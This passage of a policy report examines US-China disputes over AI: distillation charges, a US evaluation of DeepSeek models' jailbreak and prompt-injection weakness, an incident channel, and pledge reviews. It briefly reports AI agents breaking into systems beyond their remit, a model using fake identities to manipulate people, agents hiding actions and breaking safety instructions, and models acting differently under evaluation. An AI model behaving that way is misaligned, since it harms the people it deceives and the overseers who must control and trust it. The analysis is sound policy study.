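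Neither dispute shows how China would have responded to the same pressure from a friendlier critic. The nearest comparison is the World Bank, which worked with Chinese regulators on the disclosure experiments of around 2000. According to Wang, these gave factories color-coded ratings without releasing the underlying data. They reduced pollution in the two provinces that tried them, and in 2005 the environment ministry recommended but did not require the system in the rest of the country. The World Bank's cooperation led to a modest voluntary program, while the embassy's uninvited readings preceded a compulsory national one. The comparison is limited, however, because by 2012 China was richer, its people had social media, and many more of them were complaining about the air.

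## American and Chinese criticism of each other's AI since 2025

Since 2025, the American and Chinese governments have criticized each other's AI on commercial, security and safety grounds. The commercial complaints are about copied technology and closed markets. The security complaints are about spying, hacking and dependence on a rival's software, and the safety complaints are about models that behave dangerously or escape human control. The most prominent accusations have concerned commerce or security, whereas the agreements the two governments reached in the fall of 2026 were mainly about safety. The agreements are therefore not evidence that either side gave in to the other's accusations.

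### Training one model on another's answers

The main commercial dispute is about distillation, or training one AI model on the outputs of another. In its simplest form, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate the answers.

Developers with full access to the stronger model, called the teacher, can do this more efficiently. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the weaker model, called the student, can learn to match those probabilities as well as the chosen words. Training reduces the quantity

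loss = −Σ (teacher's probability) × ln(student's probability)

where the sum covers all possible next words. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, a student that gives each 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69. The loss falls to about 0.33, its minimum, when the student matches the teacher exactly. Outside customers usually see only the words, so they need many more answers to learn the same thing.

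AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models from their models' outputs and do not sell access in China, so a Chinese company would have to use intermediaries or disguised accounts to get access.

American companies accused Chinese developers of distillation before the American government did. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate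 customer could easily match.

The White House took up the charge in April 2026, when President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). By late July, according to China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026), senior officials were reportedly considering investigations and sanctions.

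In early September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "aggressive, malicious and targeted distillation activities at an industrial scale". Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026) quotes this wording from Reuters.

### Two Chinese ministries reply

China's foreign and commerce ministries responded on September 9. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports. She credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance and openness, and called for the two countries to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026). She also said she hoped the United States would stop making "groundless accusations".

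The commerce ministry was harsher. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and accused the United States of double standards and of seeking a monopoly in computing power. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies.

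Neither ministry plainly denied that the six companies had distilled American models. The commerce ministry instead defended distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, disputing the rule more than the facts. Of the three responses Terman expects from a target, this is closest to deflection, though the ministry also threatened defiance.

China also threatened to retaliate only if the United States acted against Chinese companies, not if it merely repeated the accusation. Beijing seems to have been more concerned about possible sanctions than about damage to its reputation. Mao's milder answer also kept the dispute from overshadowing President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, due two weeks later.

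One of China's weaker arguments concerns timing. In July, the commerce ministry said the United States was ignoring the fact that Chinese models had come out around the same time as leading American ones, China Daily reported. The timing proves little, because a new Chinese model could have been trained on an older American model's answers.

The charge of double standards is more serious. The ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. This is a fair criticism of Americans who call distillation itself theft. It is weak against those who object to the deception, because DeepSeek's license for R1 expressly allows distillation, while Anthropic complained about fake accounts that evaded its restrictions.

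China's claim that the accusations have no legal basis also has some merit. Breaking a company's terms of service is a breach of contract, but it is unclear whether distillation also infringes copyright or steals a trade secret. The US Copyright Office holds that text produced entirely by AI has no copyright.

### Why outsiders can't tell whether the companies stopped

American developers have records of who asked their models what, and Chinese developers know what data they trained on. Outsiders can only compare the finished models, and a resemblance proves little because the web now contains so much text written by American models. DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers of their 2025 *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, but acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, which can include AI-generated text.

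This also makes compliance hard to see. If the six companies stopped using disguised accounts, the American developers would be the first to know, and even they could misread their own figures. The number of accounts they block depends on two things:

accounts blocked = abusive accounts × share detected

Suppose a developer detects and blocks 40 percent of 10,000 abusive accounts, or 4,000. If the Chinese companies then halve the number of accounts while the developer doubles its detection rate to 80 percent, it still blocks 4,000, and the published count would not reflect the companies' large concession. A falling count would also be ambiguous, as FireEye's was.

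A fairer test would apply the same detection method to records from before and after the September announcement. It would still miss accounts the method can't recognize, but a developer would not mistake better detection for a change in the companies' behavior.

Beijing didn't promise any change that the companies' conduct could be judged against. It's also unclear how far the Chinese government controls that conduct. The companies might stop because officials privately told them to, or because they feared losing American customers and chips. Either way, their conduct would change in the direction Washington wanted, but the state would have complied only in the first case.

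### Chinese models as a security risk

American officials also criticize how Chinese models behave in use. On September 30, 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, summarized the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

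CAISI tested whether the models would obey clearly malicious requests that used a common "jailbreak", wording meant to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of them, and the American models answered 8 percent. CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, by placing malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow them. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI judged inaccurate or misleading as the American models did.

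The evaluation was partly a commercial argument. It compared prices and popularity as well as security, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that American AI "dominates". This gave Chinese readers reason to suspect the motives behind it.

But Chinese researchers who distrusted CAISI could check its main claims. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run the same model and repeat the tests. In this respect the evaluation is more like the American embassy's air readings than like the distillation charge, though the comparison is imperfect because CAISI chose which tests to run and which American models to include.

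Satisfying some of CAISI's complaints would also harm China much more than satisfying others. Customers everywhere want agents that resist hijacking, so a Chinese developer has a commercial reason to fix that problem. Changing answers about politics is harder, because Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In the inequality introduced earlier, P, the harm from changing the policy, is small for the security flaw and large for political answers. Later Chinese models should therefore improve on security but hardly at all on politics. Even that result wouldn't show that American criticism had worked, since customers might have demanded the same security fixes without it.

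In 2026 the debate moved from the flaws of Chinese models to Americans' dependence on them. On November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs found that startups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize. They named Airbnb and DoorDash among the users, called the trend a security risk, and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

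The chairs mostly asked Americans to change, so China could neither comply with their main recommendations nor defy them. Researchers who counted the report as shaming and then looked for a Chinese concession would wrongly conclude that the shaming had failed.

China's commerce ministry had already cited American users in its defense, pointing out in July that nearly 200 US startups had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. The psychological research described earlier suggests this could be effective because Americans would probably take criticism of American policy better from other Americans than from Beijing.

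### What China criticizes

China's main complaint is that the United States wants to keep advanced AI and the chips that run it for itself and its friends. In its September statement, the commerce ministry said Washington was trying to stop other countries from sharing in the benefits of AI innovation. On November 16, a reporter asked Mao about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. Mao called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to dividing the field by ideology or forming closed and exclusive circles (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

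Other countries are an important audience for this argument. In July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026). These governments may care more about getting a good model cheaply than about who distilled whose model. China can gain their approval by criticizing American restrictions even if Washington never changes them.

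On the day Mao spoke, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A researcher coding the American response would have to record it as defiance, because it moved the United States further from what China wanted. But there is no sign that Chinese criticism provoked the new rules, which continued an existing policy. The same caution applies to Chinese conduct that looks defiant after American criticism.

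The restrictions may also be reducing American leverage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced AI chip that American companies may sell them under license, because China was trying to build its own supply. He thought the Chinese were probably many years behind. Asia Times reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. If they are right, R, the value of the relationship at stake, will shrink, and China will have less to lose by refusing American demands.

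The two countries also criticize each other over security. After his visit to Beijing in May 2026, Trump told reporters that he had raised cybersecurity with Xi, and that Xi had talked about American attacks. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* calls Trump's comments unprecedented. Xi had complained in private, and Trump himself made the complaint public, apparently without embarrassment. Criticism has little power to shame a leader who doesn't mind admitting to the conduct.

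### Safety incidents and shared risks

Incidents involving American AI models had given Beijing grounds for criticism. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In a British security test, an Anthropic model created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

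The Chinese commerce ministry did not cite either incident in its September statement, even though it was looking for examples of American double standards. Accusing American companies of losing control of their models could have raised the same questions about Chinese models. It would also have fit badly with China's argument that AI should spread freely.

When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for stricter regulation of frontier AI, Chinese officials and state-backed media accused him of "fearmongering" to help the United States win the AI race. Trump similarly dismissed fears about AI destroying humanity as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China.

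Both sides soon sounded more worried. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, treated models that escape human control as a problem for both countries. It said the two countries first needed to agree on what counts as a serious risk, then on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a government that failed to report one.

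### Talks continued between the accusations

The table shows the main accusations and restrictions of 2026 alongside the two governments' talks about AI.

| Date in 2026 | Accusation or restriction | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| April | White House memo accuses Chinese entities of stealing frontier AI | |
| May | | Trump visits Beijing; China announces an AI dialogue |
| July 21 | | Reuters reports that a dialogue is planned |
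| July 27 | China accuses the United States of "AI hegemony" over threatened sanctions | |
| Early September | American agencies name six Chinese companies; China threatens countermeasures | |
| September 20 | | Officials discuss a channel for AI concerns |
| September 23–25 | | Xi visits Washington; the leaders agree on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 16 | United States tightens chip restrictions; China criticizes closed AI groups | |
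| November 19 | | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| November 20 | House chairs' report; Bessent calls Chinese models "dangerous" | |

China had already announced an AI dialogue after the May summit, so it did not agree to talk because American agencies had named its companies. According to CSIS, the United States had issued no similar statement at the time. China's commerce ministry cited the leaders' agreement to hold a dialogue in its reply of September 9. China seems to have wanted the talks at least as much as the United States did, perhaps because it would take part as an equal.

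Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. This account helped Beijing present its participation as a sign of strength.

Eleven days after the ministries' replies, the two countries' economic officials met to prepare for the summit and discussed a communication channel, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). Bessent wanted a hotline and a common understanding of major risks such as runaway AI agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). China's commerce ministry later confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Biden administration officials had already discussed AI with Chinese counterparts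 in Geneva in May 2024.

By contrast, when the United States charged Chinese officers in 2014, China suspended the joint cyber working group in response. This time the American agencies accused companies, which was less of an affront to the Chinese state. China also had more to lose in September 2026, because Xi's state visit was approaching and a deal to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods was under discussion.

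### One agreement in two versions

Each government published its own account of the September agreement, the United States in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews quotes their passages on AI side by side.

| | White House | China |
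|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's list of eight outcomes does not include this agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

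The difference in names probably has no practical effect, but it let both leaders present the agreement at home in their own terms. The 2015 commitment on commercial hacking bound both governments in the same words, whereas in 2026 they did not have to agree on what to call the technology.

Neither China's list nor the White House's passage on the dialogue mentions distillation. Neither government's text on the dialogue and channel commits a company to testing a model, protects American models from copying, or loosens a chip restriction. The two governments agreed to talk about shared dangers without settling their main complaints about each other, which made the agreement easier to reach because neither had to give up anything valuable or look weak.

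The incident channel may still be useful, but it's unclear how it would work. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report. As of mid-November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

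A warning system between rivals also requires each government to report its own companies' failures. A government that expects its rival to publicize every failure has good reason not to report them. If the United States or China used a private alert to criticize the other publicly, the other might stop sending alerts.

### Did the November talks happen?

Soon after the summit, China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). On November 10, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would move the dialogue forward, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. China's public summary of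 the September agreement had mentioned neither subject.

Trump and Xi met on November 19. Yang and Wang (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, report that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Their report for Xinhua, China's state news agency, uses Trump's term "super intelligence" only for his proposal to cooperate on it, and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's remarks. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between the countries as a whole, not for AI specifically, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

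Trump's support for cooperation had limits. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported his opposition to international rules on the day of the meeting. Xi could therefore appear the more responsible leader to countries that want such rules, without accusing the United States of anything.

The following day, Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. Yang and Wang's account of the meeting mentions only the general principle of human control. The leaders may have discussed military AI and China chose not to publicize it, or Bessent may have turned Xi's general principle into something more specific. On November 28, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to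 keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

It is unclear whether the separate AI exchange due in November took place. As of November 17, the governments had not announced a date, and a week later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but that did not replace a meeting where officials could define what counts as an incident or decide whom to call.

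### How far this counts as defiance

China openly rejected the American accusation about distillation, as the theory predicts for criticism from a rival. But China might have rejected the accusation even from a friend. The inequality predicts this because distillation is a cheap way for a company to catch up, which makes P large, and because admitting to it could have exposed Chinese companies to sanctions.

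To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how Beijing responds when a friendlier government complains about the same practice. They could also look at how Washington treats its allies. If American agencies found that a French or South Korean company had distilled American models through disguised accounts, they could accuse the company publicly or raise the matter quietly with its government. A study of public disputes alone would miss the cases that allies settled in private.

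It is also too early to judge China's conduct. By early December 2026, less than three months had passed since American agencies named the six companies. The 2015 promise on hacking came sixteen months after the American charges that helped produce it, and FireEye's figures on intrusions came later still.

The sequence shows that rivals can accuse each other publicly and still begin to cooperate on a related subject within weeks. This happened twice in 2026, after the April memo and after the September accusation.

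## What the findings suggest for criticism of frontier AI practices

Most of the evidence on how a critic's identity affects its success comes from human rights, with some from climate policy. AI differs enough from both that governments should be cautious about applying the numerical estimates to it. Still, allies probably have the same reasons to stay quiet about each other's AI practices, and criticism from rivals probably meets the same suspicion.

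### What carries over from human rights

The findings about listeners should carry over best to criticism of AI practices. Someone who assumes that a foreign government means harm will probably do so whether the complaint is about prisons or chatbots. An ally that fears losing trade or military protection has the same reason to keep quiet about either. The size of the effect is less certain to carry over. Critics one standard deviation closer to the target gained about 6 points in UN human rights reviews, but governments there were making promises they could later neglect.

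A government can order its own police to stop torturing prisoners, but if a company skips a safety test, the government has to decide to intervene, find the legal power to do so and make the company obey. The government could therefore sincerely accept a foreign complaint and still fail to act on it. Companies take part in much of the diplomacy over AI, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that governments still set the agenda, negotiate and carry out commitments. So it makes sense to criticize a government even when a company is at fault.

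Safety tests take time, and developers have little to spare. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3 percent on benchmark scores in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. In the inequality introduced earlier, such close competition raises P, the harm from changing the policy. A government might then refuse friends and rivals alike, and the critic's identity would matter less than it does for a reform that would do little harm.

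Military uses raise P further. The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but later joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against a similar one, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The US delegation objected to a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control.

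AI critics usually can't cite a treaty that the target has ratified, as human rights critics often can, because most international commitments on AI have no legal force. Natorski cites a UN advisory body that counted hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles but found no comprehensive global framework for coordinating them. The US and Chinese governments don't agree on whether distilling a competitor's model is wrong.

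A critic has a stronger case when holding the target to its own promise. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to assess the severe risks of their most advanced models before releasing them. Tingley and Tomz found that foreign criticism hurt the American government most when the government had partly kept a specific promise. A company that runs only some of its promised tests is in a similar position.

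Outsiders can sometimes test a claim about an AI system themselves, as they can with DeepSeek's published models, which also gives AI critics an advantage that human rights critics rarely have. But a published model won't show whether its developer ran a particular test before release, because the weights contain no record of it. Tests of behavior can also mislead. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in the discussion reported by China Daily that some systems may behave differently once they recognize that someone is evaluating them.

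### One complaint, made five ways

Suppose an American developer promises to test each new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks and to publish the results. It then releases a model without running the tests. Critics want it to run them now and publish what it finds.

If the Chinese government publicly accused an American AI company of releasing a model without testing it, Washington would probably call this an attempt to slow down American AI and ask what tests Chinese developers run. American opponents of testing rules could say that such rules would please Beijing. The accusation would be most likely to persuade third parties, such as a foreign ministry or a bank that uses the model, which could then ask the company for the missing results. Its main weakness would be a lack of proof, because Beijing could show that the company had published no results but couldn't show that it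 had run no tests.

A partner of the United States, such as Britain or Japan, could say that it will keep the model out of its public services until it sees the results. The company would probably supply something, and American officials would have little to gain from a quarrel. The partner has more leverage over the company, which wants the contract, than over Washington, which supplies the partner's security. If the plan fails, it will most likely be because a government that depends on American weapons and models decides that one missing report isn't worth a dispute and never makes the demand.

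In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts created by the UN General Assembly, studied the incident. That September, its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that the immediate lesson was the neglect of basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

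The panel's findings don't need UN approval, so no government can strike out a sentence. The panel could report that it had found no sign of the promised tests, and other governments could cite this without seeming to side with China. But its mandate covers only non-military uses and allows it to inform governments, not tell them what to do. Washington would probably ignore the report. The panel would also need the company's records to establish what happened, and the company could refuse to share them.

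American experts who complain avoid the resistance that people show toward outsiders, and Congress or a regulator can act on their advice without appearing to obey a foreign power. The company would find it hard to ignore detailed criticism from researchers its own staff respect. But the people who know most about the missing tests work for the company and may have signed confidentiality agreements, and many academics rely on it for funding or access. Praise from Beijing could also hurt the critics, as Soviet sympathy hurt the American civil rights movement.

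If the developer were Chinese, local experts could speak only if the government tolerated it. The campaign for air-quality data suggests they would do best to ask for tests that would protect Chinese users, without mentioning American complaints.

Chinese officials could ask in private through the planned channel for AI incidents. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting the channel with "selective sharing", which could include discussing information that is already public, China Daily reported. A missing test report would suit that approach. American officials could ask the company about it without anyone accusing them of weakness. They could also do nothing without consequence, and no outsider would know. A skipped test also may not count as an incident, at least until the model causes harm.

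This last problem is a reason for routine contact. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular talks before an emergency. Officials who already spoke every month could raise a small failure without making it sound like an accusation.

The order in which critics use these routes matters. A private question can come before a public accusation, but once Beijing has condemned the company, officials in Washington lose most of the political cover a quiet answer would have given them. A partner may also find it harder to speak after Beijing has, because it would appear to side with China.

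### The critics most likely to be heeded may say nothing

A critic can't win a concession without speaking, so its contribution depends on two chances:

chance of a concession = chance the critic speaks × chance the target heeds it

In the invented numbers below, the ally is three times as persuasive as the rival but only a quarter as likely to speak.

| Critic | Speaks | Heeded if it speaks | Concession | Speaks and meets refusal |
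|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Rival | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Across 100 such complaints, the rival would win 16 concessions and the ally 12. The rival's concessions might also be larger. Terman told UChicago News that leaders who criticize a friend take steps to avoid a very negative reaction. Asking for less is one way to do that. If an ally asks only for a summary of the tests while the rival asks for the full results, the ally will succeed more often but achieve less each time.

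But the calculation treats a refusal as harmless, and a refusal can have its own cost. American regulators might have been about to require the tests anyway, then drop the idea because it would now look like giving in to Beijing. The rival meets refusal eight times as often as the ally, so it has many more chances to do this kind of damage. Suppose, to keep things simple, that only the rival's refused complaints cause it. If one refusal in 16 costs a set of tests that would otherwise have taken place, the rival's net contribution falls to the ally's level:

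0.16 − 0.64 × 1/16 = 0.12

If one refusal in four does so, the rival's criticism has no net effect. Whether rivals help or harm depends heavily on this rate, which nobody has measured for AI.

Allies could also speak up more. With these numbers, an ally would match the rival by raising its chance of speaking from 0.2 to about 0.27, as long as the target still heeded it 60 percent of the time. But the target might heed it less often. Allies currently choose the complaints they feel most strongly about, so additional ones would probably be weaker. Targets may also take an ally seriously partly because it complains so rarely.

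### Which states could criticize as friends

Several US partners could judge a frontier model. Britain's government testers have already examined an Anthropic model, and Japan, South Korea, Canada and France also have strong AI researchers. These partners' independence is more doubtful. France, South Korea and Canada have their own AI companies, so Washington could dismiss a complaint from any of them as an attempt to help a competitor. All these countries except France also rely on the United States for much of their defense.

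American allies recently disagreed with Washington over AI without changing its position. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did China and Russia, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. The American delegate said Washington would "not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The vote is an imperfect test of how Washington responds to allied criticism, because the allies were supporting an institution rather than criticizing American conduct.

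America's European allies don't always side with the UN. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), a General Assembly committee approved a draft on AI governance on November 25 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. Their shared opposition could make European governments more credible critics in Washington. If they asked about one company's missing tests, American officials would have less reason to suspect a plan to put AI under UN control.

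Many of China's friends have joined its new Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, including Russia, Pakistan, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa and Serbia, and notes that most of them have limited technical capabilities. The organization promises members training and access to AI, so those with the least expertise may have the most to lose by complaining about a Chinese developer. Russia has more expertise than most members but little reason to embarrass Beijing.

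China responds differently to friends. At its UN human rights review in 2018, South Korea and Mali both recommended steps toward ratifying the main treaty on civil and political rights. China accepted Mali's recommendation and only noted South Korea's. One pair of answers proves little, but it suggests that China might also take criticism of its AI practices better from a friendly state. The difficulty is that Mali needed no laboratory to recommend ratification, but would struggle to find a dangerous flaw in a Chinese AI model.

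Brazil may be the best candidate among the members. It has a sizable research community, trades heavily with China and also deals with the United States, so it would not depend entirely on China's goodwill. Singapore, which isn't a member, has its own AI safety institute and good relations with both powers, but it also has a lot to lose from offending either.

Independent laboratories could fill the gap in expertise by doing the testing, and a friendly government could deliver the results. Malaysia, for example, could ask Beijing about a flaw that researchers in several countries had confirmed. Malaysia would need to understand the evidence well enough to defend it, or Chinese officials would suspect that someone else had written the complaint.

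### Reviewing AI pledges

A regular review would partly solve the problem of silence, because governments would expect criticism and an ally could offer it without starting a quarrel. The UN's existing Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the scientific panel informs, is a possible venue. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges the new co-chairs to use the panel's work to guide preparations for the second meeting. The co-chairs could also set aside a session for governments to report on AI pledges.

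The United States would probably stay away, as it has from its own human rights review. A review that questioned only China would look like an accusation, and Beijing would have good reason to leave too. The two governments' AI dialogue, or a small group of countries with frontier developers, may therefore be a more realistic place to start. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same Brookings discussion that arms control isn't a suitable model yet, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data. According to China Daily, he thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. A review of voluntary pledges would fit that advice.

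#### Who reviews

In a review, experts could write a factual report on what a developer did, which takes technical skill to establish. Governments could then make recommendations based on the report, because getting the developer to change requires pressure.

Governments will disagree over who serves as an expert. States nominate and elect the members of the UN's human rights committees, and Maastricht University's *When states elect the experts* examines how independent such members can be of their home governments. The Associated Press reported that Ukraine abstained in the vote on the AI panel because it objected to a Russian member.

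People who review AI companies can also have ties to them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) points out that four of the panel's 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies. It adds that the panel's thematic briefs, such as the one on OpenAI, receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Experts from industry could advise on methods but stay out of reports on their employer or its competitors. This would be better than excluding them all, which would remove many of the people who know how companies test models.

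#### Whether to name the critics

When a recommendation carries a country's name, as in UN human rights reviews, the target can please an ally by accepting it, but the ally also risks retaliation. Anonymity would remove both the risk and this incentive to accept. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that anonymity raises an ally's chance of speaking from 0.2 to 0.5 and halves its chance of being heeded when it speaks from 0.6 to 0.3. Its overall chance of winning a concession rises from 0.12 to 0.15. If anonymity instead cut the chance of being heeded to 0.2, the overall chance would fall to 0.10.

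A compromise would let governments submit questions confidentially to the experts, who would combine similar ones. Several countries could then sign each final recommendation, so that no ally faced the target's anger alone. The organizers could also draw lots to decide which country presents each recommendation. Researchers would then have a random assignment of critics to identical demands, which they have lacked in the human rights reviews.

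#### Whether both powers answer the same questions

Governments that criticize AI practices abroad should hold their own developers to the same standards, because it is fair and because it weakens the complaint about double standards. Each government could report which tests its leading developers promised, which they finished before release, who outside the company could check the results, and what happened when a model failed.

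A review of pledges, however, rewards developers that promise little. Suppose one company promises ten tests and runs eight, while another promises two and runs both. The first would score 80 percent and the second 100 percent, even though the first ran four times as many tests. To avoid this, the two governments would need to agree on a short list of tests that every frontier developer should run, and report on these separately from any additional promises.

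Reviewers who ask the same questions about Chinese and American models may also scrutinize them unequally. Outsiders can run their own tests on a Chinese model whose weights are public, but they need permission to examine a closed American model in the same detail. Beijing could fairly object to this disparity unless American developers gave reviewers special access. Chinese developers would have to give the same access to their closed models.

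Follow-up would have to be much faster than in human rights reviews. UPR Info (2026) proposes that governments use the formal adoption of a human rights review to announce priorities and timelines for the recommendations they have accepted. Reviewers of AI practices could ask for the same, but with deadlines in months. If AI reviews were as far apart as human rights reviews, a developer would have replaced the reviewed model several times before the next review.

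### The case for letting rivals accuse

A rival state has the motive and the money to look for failures that a friendly state would rather not find. Its findings can help other countries even if the target changes nothing. When American testers reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack, a hospital in Kenya or a tax office in Brazil could take precautions regardless of how Beijing responded. A Chinese test of an American model could likewise help buyers in Europe.

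A public accusation also leaves a dated record. If the hypothetical American model later helped someone attack a power grid, the developer couldn't claim that nobody had noticed the missing tests. Legislators, insurers and courts could ask why it had ignored the warning. Domestic critics might use the evidence sooner, as Chinese activists used the American embassy's air-quality readings, provided they could check it without trusting the foreign government that supplied it.

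Governments will be tempted to abuse public criticism of AI practices. If Beijing and Washington each make dozens of weak accusations a year, other countries will learn to ignore both, even when one of them is right. Publishing a flaw can also show attackers how to exploit it, so a critic that finds a serious one should tell the developer first and allow time to fix it, as security researchers commonly do.

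The charge of hypocrisy is harder to avoid, but a critic can weaken it by testing its own companies in the same way. In the example, China could run the missing cyberattack tests on both the American model and the leading Chinese ones, then publish the method and every score. The American developer would probably dispute its model's score, but to do so convincingly it would have to run the tests and publish its own figures.
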